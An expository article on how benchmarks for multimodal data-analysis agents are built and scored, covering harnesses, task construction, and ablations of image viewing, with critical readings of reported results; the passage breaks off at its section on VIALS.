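# Benchmarks for multimodal data-analysis agents: task design, tool access and what the scores measure

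## Data-analysis agents and the parts of a test

A data-analysis agent is an AI system that is given a set of files and a question about them. It runs code on the files, reads the output and decides what to try next until it has an answer. A multimodal agent can also process images, so its files may include photographs, charts and scanned pages as well as spreadsheets. *InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's Advanced Data Analysis, which ran code on users' data files, as the first commercial product of this sort.

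Researchers use benchmarks to compare these agents. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of marking the answers, and its headline result is usually one percentage. Whether that percentage measures analytic skill, as people tend to assume, depends on details of the test that it doesn't show. A small example task can illustrate most of these details.

### The traffic problem

BabelBench is a benchmark by researchers at the technology company ByteDance (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024). In one problem, the agent gets a photograph of a road in heavy traffic and a CSV file (a plain-text table) of the traffic volume at different hours of one day. The agent has to work out which hour the photograph shows.

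The model that does the analysis is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including code. It cannot open a file or run anything by itself, so it needs surrounding software, called the harness. The harness sends the model the question, some instructions and a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its next message. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, and the model inside it is the agent's backbone. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where a faulty script cannot damage anything outside. The files for one task make up the workspace.

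A good run on the traffic problem might go like this:

1. The agent runs a few lines of Python that load the table and print its columns. Two of them matter, "Hour" and "traffic volume". (BabelBench's own harness puts an overview of the columns in the opening message, which saves a round.)
2. The question speaks of a "peak period", so the agent has to connect that phrase with large numbers in the volume column. It sorts the rows. Two hours stand out, 9 in the morning and 9 at night.
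3. It looks at the photograph, which shows a road after dark. That excludes the morning.
4. It submits 21 as the hour, and the loop ends.

How the agent sees the photograph in step 3 depends on the harness. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, gives the agent only the paths of its files, as text. The agent has four tools, which run code, load an image into the model's view, search the web and end the session. An agent in that harness could finish the traffic problem without opening the photograph.

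After the agent's last step, a grader compares the submission with the reference answer, which is treated as correct. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole test in symbols for a benchmark of 410 data tasks. The input is a pair (*q*, *W*), the question and the workspace. At step *t* the agent is in a state *s*ₜ, which consists of everything it has done and seen so far plus its working memory. A policy π turns that state into an action, *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ). An action is either Call(τ, θ), which calls tool τ with inputs θ, or Answer(*Ŷ*), which submits the result *Ŷ* and ends the run. The agent does not see the reference result *Y* or the comparison rules *c*, which in DataSpace are rules for matching whole tables. The score is 1 if *Ŷ* is equivalent to *Y* under *c*, and 0 if not.

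That score measures only the last action. In the traffic problem, the table alone leaves two candidates, so an agent that ignored the photograph and picked a peak at random would get the point half the time. Otherwise it would submit the wrong hour, with no error message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, call this a silent failure and consider it a dangerous class of failure in data analysis, because code that runs without errors looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

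A run leaves a record that researchers can read afterwards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this record a "transcript" and a single attempt at a task a "trial". The guide also distinguishes the agent harness, which runs the loop, from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, stores the transcripts and adds up the scores. ("Harness" on its own means the agent harness.) Anthropic's engineers point out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. A score therefore applies to the combination, though leaderboards often list only the model.

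### What neighbouring tests leave out

Without the loop, the traffic problem is reduced to a question such as whether the photograph shows day or night. Many well-known tests of vision-language models have this single-turn form, in which the model receives one message with an image and a question and gives one answer. Such tests can still be very hard. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 charts from professional practice, including survival curves, wind maps and candlestick charts. The models received each chart in a single message and had no tools, so they could not crop or zoom. The best of 30 configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, answered 45.0% correctly in July 2026, when leading models were scoring 80 to 90% on older chart tests.

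In a single-turn test, the model never chooses which file to open, computes anything from raw data, or gets a result back that could change its answer. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting a system as a data agent only if its later actions can depend on what it observed earlier. But errors are easier to trace in a single-turn test. A wrong answer in Chartography most likely comes from a misread chart or missing domain knowledge, while a wrong answer to the traffic problem could come from an error in the code, in reading the photograph, in combining the two, or in formatting the submission.

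The two kinds of test differ in the number of steps they require. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 everyday tasks built around photographs and screenshots, such as matching flooring across pictures of a house and then working out what it will cost. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 12.67 rounds of tool calls per task, compared with between about 3 and 5 on five earlier tests of multimodal agents.

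Other benchmarks keep the loop but leave out images. InfiAgent-DABench has 257 public questions about 52 CSV files, which the agent answers by writing Python, running it in a sandbox and correcting its own mistakes. Hu and colleagues excluded data visualisation from the skills they covered, reasoning that a question which requires a chart can hardly have one checkable answer. That is a fair reason, but it means the benchmark doesn't test visual skills. An agent with only the skills it covers could find the two peak hours but go no further.

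The format is still in use, and weaker models still do poorly on it. In *GRACE*, Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) ran 246 of the InfiAgent-DABench questions in November 2026 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. A single attempt was correct 39% of the time. Software that ran several attempts in parallel, chose among the results and retried when none was defensible raised this to 71%. Leading models also get many database questions wrong. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents 104 queries across 17 datasets and four database systems, without images, and the best agent solved 57% on one attempt. In 90% of the failures, the agent had planned or coded the analysis wrongly. Choosing the wrong data was rarely the cause.

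Some tests have the agent operate software the way a person does. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives the agent screenshots of a desktop, and the agent responds with mouse actions at pixel coordinates. *Spider2-V* (2024) combines clicking with code in 20 professional applications for data work. Singh and colleagues object that clicking tests mix reasoning with mouse control, so an agent may know the answer but fail to click the right button. The grader also often checks the state of the machine afterwards, such as a file or a setting, which an agent can get right without drawing any conclusion from data.

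### BabelBench and its results

BabelBench was an early attempt to combine images, tables and code execution in one test. Fifteen experts produced 491 problems, each with its data, answer and marking rules, and each reviewed by a second expert. Five experts then chose 10 to 30 problems from each of ten skill categories, 247 in total, considering difficulty, the range of abilities required and the risk that models had already met the material in training. Six of the categories concern perception (counting, colours, celebrities and logos, artworks, printed text, landmarks) and four concern reasoning (common sense, space, logic, mathematics). The writers deliberately included traps, such as partly hidden objects to count and characters that are easy to confuse.

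Each question specifies the name and data type of the answer, so a program can extract the answer from the model's reply and apply the rule for that type. A whole number must match exactly, and a decimal must fall within a tolerance. Text may have to match exactly or only contain the right phrase, and the order of a list may or may not count. The hour in the traffic problem is one of the easiest kinds of answer to mark.

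Wang and colleagues tested 13 systems. They ran the ChatGPT 4 product by hand in mid-May 2024 and the other twelve through a harness they had adapted from InfiAgent-DABench. ChatGPT 4 came first, solving 104 of 247 problems (42.11%). Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.01%, GPT-4o 32.39% and GPT-4 31.98%, while the best open model, InternVL, scored 7.69%. Even in the easy tier, ChatGPT 4 solved only 55.93% of the problems. These scores are out of date, since every model tested is several generations old.

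ChatGPT 4 scored ten points higher than GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that training data matched to the execution environment could help. That may be right, but ChatGPT also had its own tools and instructions, and the GPT-4 in the comparison was a version from June 2023, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

They had also expected problems with both an image and a table to be the hardest, and reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not fit the expectation. How much weight can this bear? The published results are percentages without group sizes, but the sizes follow from them. Every score for problems without an image is a multiple of one eleventh, and the remaining columns fit only if 121 problems had both an image and a table, 115 had just an image and 11 had just a table. With those sizes the percentages turn back into counts:

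| System | Image and table (121) | Image only (115) | Table only (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4 | 48 (39.67%) | 50 (43.48%) | 6 (54.55%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 (38.02%) | 34 (29.57%) | 4 (36.36%) |
| GPT-4o | 38 (31.40%) | 39 (33.91%) | 3 (27.27%) |
| GPT-4 | 45 (37.19%) | 28 (24.35%) | 6 (54.55%) |

GPT-4o is an exception only because it solved 3 of the 11 table-only problems. If it had solved one more, the combined problems would have been its worst group, as Wang and colleagues predicted. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 11 is about 10% to 57%, so almost any comparison with that column is uninformative.

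The two large groups are a better place to look. Ten of the 13 systems did worse on problems with both an image and a table than on problems with an image alone, which is what the team expected. Gemini 1.5 Pro went the other way by 8 points, a gap that chance can easily produce in groups of this size. GPT-4 went the other way by 13 points, and that is harder to wave off, although with 13 systems to search through, one such gap doesn't prove much. (The third exception, the open model LLaVa, solved 5 problems in one group and 4 in the other.)

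Wang and colleagues guess that a second source sometimes helps because it brings extra information. In the traffic problem, for example, the table narrows the day to two hours before the agent looks at anything else. In another problem they describe, the people in a picture are hard to recognise until the agent reads the list of names in the table. The explanation is plausible, but their numbers cannot confirm it, because the groups contain different problems and nobody reran a problem without its table.

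AgentVista shows a similar pattern and has the same weakness. Thirteen of its 14 models scored higher on tasks with several images than on tasks with one, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, rose from 23.68% to 36.84%. Su and colleagues suggest that the additional views clear up ambiguities. But all 14 models faced the same tasks, so the shared pattern may only mean that the tasks with several images were easier. Under either explanation, the number of files in a workspace does not reliably indicate how hard the task is.

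The BabelBench team also read the runs of three systems on 15 randomly chosen questions. ChatGPT 4 and GPT-4 mostly made errors in matching items across the text, image and table, in specialist knowledge and in reasoning. The sample is small, and an early mistake often made later steps impossible to judge, so the individual cases are more useful than the error counts. In one case, GPT-4 misread the code "WP0" in an image as "WPO", with a letter instead of a zero at the end, and its search of the table failed. It didn't correct the code in its first two attempts and then fixed it without comment on the third, although looking at the table would have revealed the mistake immediately. In another case, it had to name colours in a picture and first wrote code to detect them, then looked at the picture directly only after getting errors. Singh and colleagues describe a similar habit in the far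 stronger models of 2026, which tend to convert a workspace to plain text and run character-recognition software on it when they could look at the pages themselves.

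## How tasks are built from several kinds of file

In the traffic problem, an agent can't determine the hour from the table or the photograph alone. A task like this requires combination, meaning that no single file in the workspace, together with the question, is enough to work out the answer.

Other tasks come with many files but need only one. Task 82 of DataSpace, the benchmark of 410 data tasks by Li and colleagues, asks which of two transfers of shares in the same company started from the higher percentage held. A short video shows each transfer in its own row, with the percentage held before and after. The workspace also has other files about companies, but an agent that finds and reads the video can ignore them.

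The number of files in a task doesn't show whether solving it requires combining them. To find out, someone has to solve the task and note which files the solution uses. How far to trust the result depends partly on where the task came from. Benchmark builders take tasks mainly from experts' own work, the conclusions of published reports, and questions in older database benchmarks.

### Tasks from experts' work

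Professionals can write tasks based on their own work. Singh and colleagues report that experts with at least five years' experience spent 3 to 8 hours on each MKA task, and a second expert reviewed it. For *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), thirty experts spent over 600 hours preparing 600 tasks from the practice of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Many of these tasks had the same structure and differed only in their parameters or data, so the team labelled the skills that each task uses, then repeatedly picked the task that added the most skills not yet covered. This left 102 tasks.

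Files from real work have flaws that task designers don't have to invent. The Ant Group data, for example, contain noise, very uneven distributions and feature leakage, where a column reveals the value that a model is supposed to predict. The drawback is that an expert has to work out each answer, and its correctness depends on how careful the expert and the reviewer are.

### Working backwards from a report

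An analyst normally starts with data and ends with a conclusion. Qi, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *DATACROSS*, reversed the order to build the 200 tasks of DataCrossBench, and they call the method reverse synthesis. It has five steps:

1. The team collected authoritative reports on finance, healthcare, information technology and retail.
2. A language model extracted analytical goals and findings from the reports, and experts verified them.
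3. A model wrote scripts that generate tables from which the findings follow. Experts could set conditions, such as a sales table of 3,000 rows that contradicts the report's summary by 5%. The team asked for scripts because models that write out data directly tend to make up numbers.
4. Annotators ran checks on the files and repaired crashes and inconsistencies.
5. Once the tables were finished, the team added text files and images, such as charts.

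Annotators then reviewed each task for "cross-source necessity", meaning that no single file was enough to answer the question. This criterion matches the definition of combination, but it doesn't guarantee that a task needs its images. A question that needs only two CSV files would meet it, and a chart drawn from a finished table may only repeat what the table contains.

Qi and colleagues call tasks without images Easy and tasks with at least one image Hard, and they report that every system scored lower on the Hard tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL fell from 0.394 to 0.229 and GPT-4o from 0.400 to 0.360. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, scoring 0.360 on Easy tasks and 0.359 on Hard ones, which could mean that it read the images well or that it completed the tasks without them.

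### Converting database questions

Li and colleagues started from two English benchmarks of database questions, one on finance (the source of 363 tasks) and one on hospital records (47 tasks). Each question comes with a database and a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, that computes the answer. The method depends on being able to rerun this query after the data have changed. Converting the questions into DataSpace tasks takes four steps.

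**Translation.** The team chose the language of the question and the language of the database separately, so a Chinese question may come with English tables. In 265 of the 410 tasks, the question and the files mix the two languages. A language model proposed the translations, and a program applied them so that a company's name changes in the same way in every table and in the query. As a check, the team ran the new query on the new database. If D₀ and σ₀ are the original database and query, D₁ and σ₁ the translated ones, and τ the translation of values, then the two results have to match:

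Exec(D₁, σ₁) ≅ τ(Exec(D₀, σ₀))

This catches a broken query but not a question whose meaning has drifted, so a model also compared each question with its query.

**Sampling.** Many of the source questions share a few databases, and reusing these would have made the workspaces repetitive. For each task, the team therefore kept every table but only a sample of its rows, including those the query depends on, such as rows that match its conditions or link one table to another. Running the query on this smaller database D₂ gives the reference answer, Exec(D₂, σ₁). Removing rows can change a total or a ranking, so this answer may differ from the one in the source benchmark, and an agent could not rely on having memorised the original.

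A program assigned each table to one or more file formats without using the question, the query or the answer. The formats were CSV, JSON (a text format for records), SQLite (a database in a single file), Markdown and PDF. For CSV, JSON and SQLite, another program read the file back and confirmed that it still contained the same table. For Markdown and PDF, a language model turned the table into a long report. In Task 310, the report splits one row of laboratory results between two passages. One passage links event 142456 to a patient, a hospital admission and a time, and the other gives the test result, 151 iu/l. To recover the row, an agent has to connect the passages through the event number.

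The team also made videos for some tasks, working from each task's question and query. The query for Task 193, which concerns freezes on shareholders' shares, requires the security code to be 600180 and the freeze to cover at least 5% of total shares. The team moved both conditions from the question to a video, where an early scene identifies the security and a later one shows a settings panel with a cutoff of 5.00%. The remaining question is which records of "the monitored security" meet the alert threshold defined in the video. The agent has to find the conditions there and apply them to a table in the SQLite file. A record covering 15 million shares passes because its listed percentage is 5.98%, while one covering 21 million shares fails because its percentage is 2.4%. An agent that skipped the video and guessed that the largest freezes trigger the alert would get these two records wrong.

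Task 82, with its two share transfers, is an example of the other use of video. When a query was simple and its result short, the team could put the result itself in the video.

Two members of a panel of eleven experts reviewed each task, first solving it using only the question and workspace. They then saw the reference answer, and both had to accept it and agree on how to compare submissions with it. If they disagreed, the team repaired the task and the same pair checked it again. The team dropped tasks that nobody could repair. Reviewers could also flag a video that the task did not need.

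A converted task can also include new material. *FDABench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps its source databases unchanged and pairs them with more than 1,600 documents, images, recordings and other files. A language model searched the databases and files and drafted questions meant to require both. One draft combined figures on liquor sales in Iowa with the state's rules on distributing bourbon. Six experts reran the queries and checked that each draft needed both kinds of source. Of 4,127 candidates, 2,007 became tasks.

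### Files present and files needed

For every DataSpace task, Li and colleagues recorded one minimal solution and the file formats it uses. The formats in the workspaces and the formats in the solutions turn out to be very different:

| Format | Workspaces that contain it | Tasks whose recorded solution uses it |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | all 410 | 58 |
| SQLite | more than 93% | 177 |
| Markdown or PDF | more than 93% for each | 135 |
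| Video | 189 | 97 |

A typical workspace has 20 files, but the recorded solution uses a single format in 276 tasks, two in 115 and three in 19. About a third of the tasks (134) therefore need more than one modality.

For that figure, Li and colleagues count each format as a modality, so a task that combines a CSV file with a SQLite database is "multimodal" even though it has no visual content. A solution that draws on two CSV files counts as single-modality, although it also combines files. The figure is an upper limit on the tasks that need more than one format. If the recorded solution uses one format, then one is enough, but if it uses two, a solution that uses only one may still exist, because the same table can appear in the workspace in several formats.

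Other benchmarks also supply more data than some tasks need. *DSABench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the right databases for a question. Of its 815 tasks, 723 list more than one database, but only 618 need several of them jointly. Some of the other multi-database tasks are ambiguous questions whose databases correspond to different interpretations. In *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark about the files on personal computers, most questions need only one modality. *HippoCamp* argues that this mirrors real use, since people often look for an answer in one kind of file. If so, a benchmark made up only of tasks that combine several kinds of file would be harder than the questions people ordinarily ask.

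### Counting the steps

Benchmark papers often call their tasks "multi-step", and some support this with a count. Li and colleagues counted the different types of operation in each DataSpace solution, such as filtering rows, sorting them, or joining two tables by matching a column they share. The tasks use between 2 and 11 types, with a median of five. Filtering occurs in 321 tasks and joins in 113. Each type is counted once per solution, so three joins add no more to the count than one.

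AgenticDataBench tasks use 23.5 skills on average, almost five times the DataSpace figure, but the two figures measure different things. Sun and colleagues took 6,510 solutions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and had a language model split them into 29,602 steps. They grouped similar steps, grouped those groups again, and had experts review the result. The final list has 433 skills. Some are kinds of analysis, such as "Time Series Analysis and Causality", and others are programming habits, such as "Helper Functions and Reusable Code". Some also overlap; for example, "Data Preprocessing and Column Management" and "Data Preprocessing and Segmentation" are separate entries. A few lines of code can therefore get several labels, and a single filter in DataSpace might get more than one if it were labelled with this list.

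The average number of skills per task also depends on how the tasks were made. Besides the 102 tasks from Ant Group, AgenticDataBench has 242 that Sun and colleagues generated for public datasets. They sampled a chain of skills that tend to follow one another in real solutions, had a model write a workflow around the chain, and then had it write a task to fit the workflow. The length of the chain was adjustable. The generated tasks average between 22.3 and 29.5 skills in each of the ten public domains, while the Ant Group tasks average between 12.9 and 20.8 in each of the five business domains. The selection at Ant Group already favoured tasks that cover many skills, so the generated tasks probably involve more skills than ordinary work at the company.

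More skills do not reliably make a task harder. The best system in the test, the model Kimi-K2.5 running in OpenAI's coding harness Codex, scored 48.8% overall. It scored 69.0% on energy tasks, which average 26.7 skills, and 44.8% on business strategy tasks, which average 12.9.

The number of steps an agent takes depends on the agent as well as the task. On AgenticDataBench, the average ranged from 13.6 to 40.2 steps across combinations of model and harness. On DataSpace, GPT-5.6 Sol used 9.0 tool actions per task and Grok 4.5 used 18.1, though their accuracy was nearly equal.

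### Which tasks agents get wrong

Li and colleagues ran six models from 2026 in the same harness and compared their accuracy on different groups of DataSpace tasks. Every model was less accurate on tasks whose solution uses several modalities and on tasks whose solution needs a join. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Model | One modality (276) | Several modalities (134) | No join (297) | Join (113) |
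|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 56.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 42.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 43.8 | 29.9 | 42.8 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.3 | 23.9 | 38.4 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.6 | 20.1 | 31.6 | 20.4 |

Tasks involving several modalities scored 1.8 to 14.0 percentage points lower than those without, and tasks requiring joins scored 9.7 to 19.8 points lower. Li and colleagues rightly call these contrasts descriptive rather than causal. As with the AgentVista results, the groups contain different tasks. Here they also overlap, since a task that links a report to a database may also need a join.

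The two strongest models may not have a modality gap. Their measured gaps are 7.6 and 1.8 points, and the 95% margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 10 points. The modality gaps for the four weaker models exceed that margin. The join gaps are close to the margin for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and exceed it for the other models.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved more of the tasks that need a video (73.2%) than of the rest (62.0%), while MiniMax M3 solved fewer (19.6% against 31.3%). The way the tasks were built may explain this difference. Some videos display the answer to a simple query, so a model that reads video well has little left to do, while a model that reads it badly has no other way to get the answer. Difficulty is only weakly related to the size of the workspace, which has a correlation of −0.19 with the number of models that solved a task.

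One of the largest gaps is between answer formats and has little to do with evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 49.3% of the tasks whose answer has several columns but only 15.2% of those whose answer has one. If the requested format can matter this much, it could also explain part of the other gaps. A cleaner experiment would ask the same question twice, with the same table supplied once as a CSV file and once as a PDF. The DataSpace software could produce both versions, but Li and colleagues compared existing tasks instead.

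### Checkable answers and realistic data

A big advantage of converted and generated tasks is that a program can compute the answers. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) took this furthest by generating an entire fictional company, with its staff, customers, sales, support tickets, recorded calls and documents. They calculated every answer from the finished records, and left out a question if it implied a single winner but two customers tied for first place.

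A question with a correct computed answer can still be unfair if agents cannot reach the facts they need. An early question in the same benchmark asked about calls and the people who took part in them, and its answer linked the two through an internal identifier. No agent working through the company's software could see that identifier, and the team only found the problem by auditing which facts an agent could reach. *SynthCorp* (2026), which also generates questions about company data, applies a similar check, keeping a question about a database change only if the change left a visible trace, such as a memo. Ambiguous wording is harder to detect automatically. *DSABench* acknowledges that its execution checks do not show that a question expresses every condition clearly.

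Generated data lack some of the disorder of real files. A generated report in DataSpace may include a correction, but it has to make clear which value is final, and the checks reject a report that gives two incompatible values for the same entry. Real records can contain conflicting figures with no indication of which is correct, and deciding which to trust can be a large part of the analysis.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tried to measure the realism of the 23 companies they generated, using a scorecard and a program that looks for signs of artificial data. They also used both tools to revise the generator. The average score rose from 61.8 to 97.0, and the share of records marked as artificial fell from 55.2% to zero. Because the generator was revised using these same tests, the final figures mainly show that the data can pass them. There was also no real company to compare with record by record.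 *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) similarly warns that generated patient data can pass checks of usefulness and still be unrealistic.

Generated tasks do not save much expert time. In AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues spent 960 expert hours on the 242 generated tasks, about 4 hours each. The 600 hours at Ant Group come to about 6 hours for each of the 102 tasks that were kept.

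AgenticDataBench contains both real business tasks and generated ones, which allows a rough check of whether the same agents do well on both. I averaged the published domain scores with equal weight to rank the 12 systems on each set. Kimi-K2.5 in Codex comes first on the generated tasks and fifth on the real ones, but this shift means little because only two points separate the top five systems on the real tasks. The same model in Smolagents, an open-source harness, comes ninth on the generated tasks and second on the real ones. This is stronger evidence that the kind of task matters, although the two sets also differ in subject matter. Until somebody compares real and generated tasks on the same subjects, a ranking on generated data is weak evidence about which agent would do best on a company's own files.

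## Does the agent need to see the images?

A task can depend on the content of an image without requiring a model that can process images. If a workspace contains a scanned invoice, for example, the agent can use a few lines of Python to run text-recognition software on the scan and return the amounts as text.

Researchers can check this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in the score. They run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with all its tools and once without the tool that loads images into the model's view. The difference is the benchmark's visual necessity:

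V = S(all tools) − S(all tools except image viewing)

The image files stay in the workspace in both runs, so V measures how much viewing the images adds, not how much their contents matter. Deleting the images is a different experiment and can have a much larger effect. *Seeing Is Solving* tested six models on 376 school mathematics questions whose figures contain information missing from the text. With the figures, the best models answered a little over half the questions correctly. Without them, the models nearly always refused to answer, and the rare correct answers came by chance.

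Agents also look at their own output. They can plot the data and look for outliers, which may be easier to notice in a plot than in a column of numbers. And they can check how a deliverable (a file they have to produce) looks, because the code that builds a slide can run without errors even when the table on it extends past the edge. Removing the viewing tool prevents both of these checks, as well as the viewing of input images.

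### Removing the viewing tool

Singh and colleagues designed MKA around files that are hard to reduce to text. Its 200 tasks cover 83 occupations and are split evenly across ten sectors. Each workspace has 2 to 45 files, with an average of 7.3. Of the 1,459 files, 43% are PDFs, including floor plans and piping diagrams, and 23% are images such as circuit drawings, CT scans and handwritten forms. The agent has to produce a file in 176 of the tasks.

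In one example task, the agent assesses which council buildings in a city are best suited to rooftop solar panels. It has to recognise the city, Nottingham, from an unlabelled map, combine building outlines with data on elevation and sunlight, and write a report with maps and a ranked table. The task is meant to require looking at the map, but the workspace also contains administrative boundaries and the council's register of buildings, so an agent may be able to identify the city without opening the map.

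For the ablation, the team ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on MKA and on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Without the viewing tool, the agent could still run code, search the web, and use the text-recognition and image-processing software in its sandbox. MKA's headline score is the weighted share of criteria that the agent's work satisfies, excluding those that earlier models already met reliably.

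| Test | Score with viewing (%) | Score without viewing (%) | Change in points | Output tokens without viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, all criteria | 88.1 | 88.2 | +0.08 | 1.05 times |
| MKA, harder criteria (headline score) | 54.34 | 48.40 | −5.94 | 1.40 times |
| MKA, all criteria | 71.89 | 67.31 | −4.58 | 1.40 times |
| MKA, easier criteria | 96.36 | 94.40 | −1.96 | 1.40 times |

For MKA, Singh and colleagues published the change in each model's score but not the score without image viewing. The scores without viewing in the table are each model's main result minus that change.

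The viewing tool made no measurable difference to scores on GDPval (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.62 to +0.78 points), and the agent took about as many turns with it as without it. GDPval workspaces include PDFs and slide decks, but Singh and colleagues explain that the information the tasks depend on is in spreadsheets and machine-readable text. The result also suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon gained little from checking how its own files looked, or at least little that the grading criteria rewarded.

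Without image viewing, the agent's headline score on MKA fell by 5.94 points, from 54.34 to 48.40 (95% interval for the drop 4.49 to 7.39), and it used 1.28 times as many turns. So MKA tests something that GDPval does not. Singh and colleagues go further and describe vision as "essential both to read inputs and to create final outputs". That is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which the agent kept about 89% of its score without viewing any images (86% to 92% across the confidence interval). Viewing images helps Gemini 4 Carbon on MKA, but most of its score does not depend on it.

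Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), the launch article by the company that hosts the benchmark's public leaderboard, makes a slightly different claim, that the visual inputs are "genuinely required to complete the task". This may well be true, because an agent that uses a script to extract a measurement from a drawing still needs the drawing. The ablation cannot settle it, since the image files were available in both runs. A third run with every image blanked out would help. If the headline score then fell to 40%, the images would be worth about 14 points, of which code alone had recovered about 8. If the score stayed near 48%, code would have recovered nothing, and most of the criteria would not depend on images.

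### Where code can replace sight

The transcripts show that, without the viewing tool, the agent ran text recognition on labels and wrote scripts to find edges and measure distances in pixels. It also printed images as text, with darker characters for darker areas, and read the result. Some of these text pictures used Braille characters, which show finer detail than ordinary letters because each dot can stand for a point in the image.

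Singh and colleagues describe two tasks in detail. One is to judge whether a workshop can make a machined part that appears only in a drawing. With the viewing tool, the agent looked at 23 crops of the drawing and found the problems with the part's geometry in all three runs. Without it, the agent worked out how many pixels made an inch by matching the printed dimensions with the pixel distances between edges. It came close to the usual score in one of two runs. In the other, it failed to notice that some holes were too close to each other and to a wall. Without the tool, the average headline score for the task fell from 76.3% to 63.3%, and the agent read 4.6 times as many input tokens.

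The other task is an audit of a road inspection. The agent has to find damage that is visible in the inspector's photographs but missing from the written log, then estimate the cost of repairs. With the viewing tool, it spotted the unlisted potholes in every run. Without the tool, it spent 67 of its 84 tool calls on image processing, including crack maps and pictures made of text characters, and concluded in every run that the photographs showed no unlisted damage. One of the character pictures shows a pothole as a dark cluster, but the agent did not recognise it. The headline score fell from 86.7% with the tool to 14.3% without it.

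Singh and colleagues report losses of 34 to 72 points on photographs and medical images in general, including radiographs, ultrasounds and pictures of circuit boards. Losses this large fit an average loss of 5.94 points only if they are fairly rare or if other tasks improved. Across 200 tasks, that average adds up to 1,188 points, which 17 to 35 tasks with losses this large would produce if viewing made no difference to the rest. The true number could be lower, since other tasks probably lost a little too, as the machined-part task did.

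The claim that vision is essential holds for some kinds of image but not for the benchmark as a whole. The evidence also comes from only one model. Another model might depend more on viewing images because it writes worse image-processing code, or less because it rarely uses the viewing tool. The agent also had internet access, so it may have found some information online that it would otherwise have read from an image.

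### Looking at its own plots

Seeing a plot it has drawn from a table can help an agent, even though the plot contains no information that the table lacks. An agent that prints only averages and a few rows may miss a pattern that is obvious in a chart.

*DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of 641 data-science problems, tests whether seeing figures helps agents. After each piece of code, its harness automatically returns the printed text, any tables, and any figures as images. In the ablation, three models worked on the same problems without receiving the figures. Model judges scored the work from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points each model gained from seeing the figures, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

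| Type of task | Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5-nano | Grok-4.1-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 0.20 (0.0 to 0.4) | 0.25 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.15 (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Exploratory data analysis | 0.31 (0.0 to 0.6) | 0.35 (0.2 to 0.5) | 0.21 (0.0 to 0.4) |
| Pattern and anomaly detection | 0.20 (−0.4 to 0.7) | 0.34 (0.0 to 0.6) | 0.31 (0.0 to 0.7) |
| Computer vision | 0.46 (0.0 to 0.9) | 0.35 (−0.3 to 0.9) | 0.37 (0.0 to 0.8) |

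All twelve differences are positive. *DSAEval* reports them as relative gains of 2.04% to 11.30%, which makes them sound larger than they are. The 11.30% is Qwen3-VL-30B's rise from 4.07 to 4.53 on computer vision, or 0.46 points on a ten-point scale. Only two of the intervals are clearly above zero, both for GPT-5-nano. Eight have a lower end that rounds to zero, and two extend below zero. The agreement among the twelve is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the models worked on the same problems and the task types can overlap.

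The computer-vision row also combines the benefit of seeing the input images with the benefit of seeing plots as feedback. In this harness, an agent sees an input image only by plotting it, so hiding the figures also hides the inputs. In one run, Grok-4.1-fast looked at plots of handwritten digits and then changed the thresholds it used to separate them. Qwen3-VL-30B used word-frequency charts to compare good and bad reviews of a video game, but it could have printed those frequencies as numbers. The rows for data analysis and exploratory analysis are therefore better evidence on plots as feedback, and the gains in those rows are at most 0.35 points.

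Even that difference may come partly from grading. *DSAEval* requires models with vision to display their figures in the notebook but lets models without vision just save them to disk. If the text-only runs used the instructions for models without vision, the judges may have received fewer figures from them, and the score would reflect what the judges saw as well as what the agent saw.

### Adding code to sight

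*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite experiment, which gives code to models that can already see. The test has 161 questions about images from life-science laboratories, such as blots, microscope pictures and maps of DNA. Each model first answered from a single message containing the question and the image. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right. The same models then worked in a loop where they could crop, enlarge and measure the image with code.

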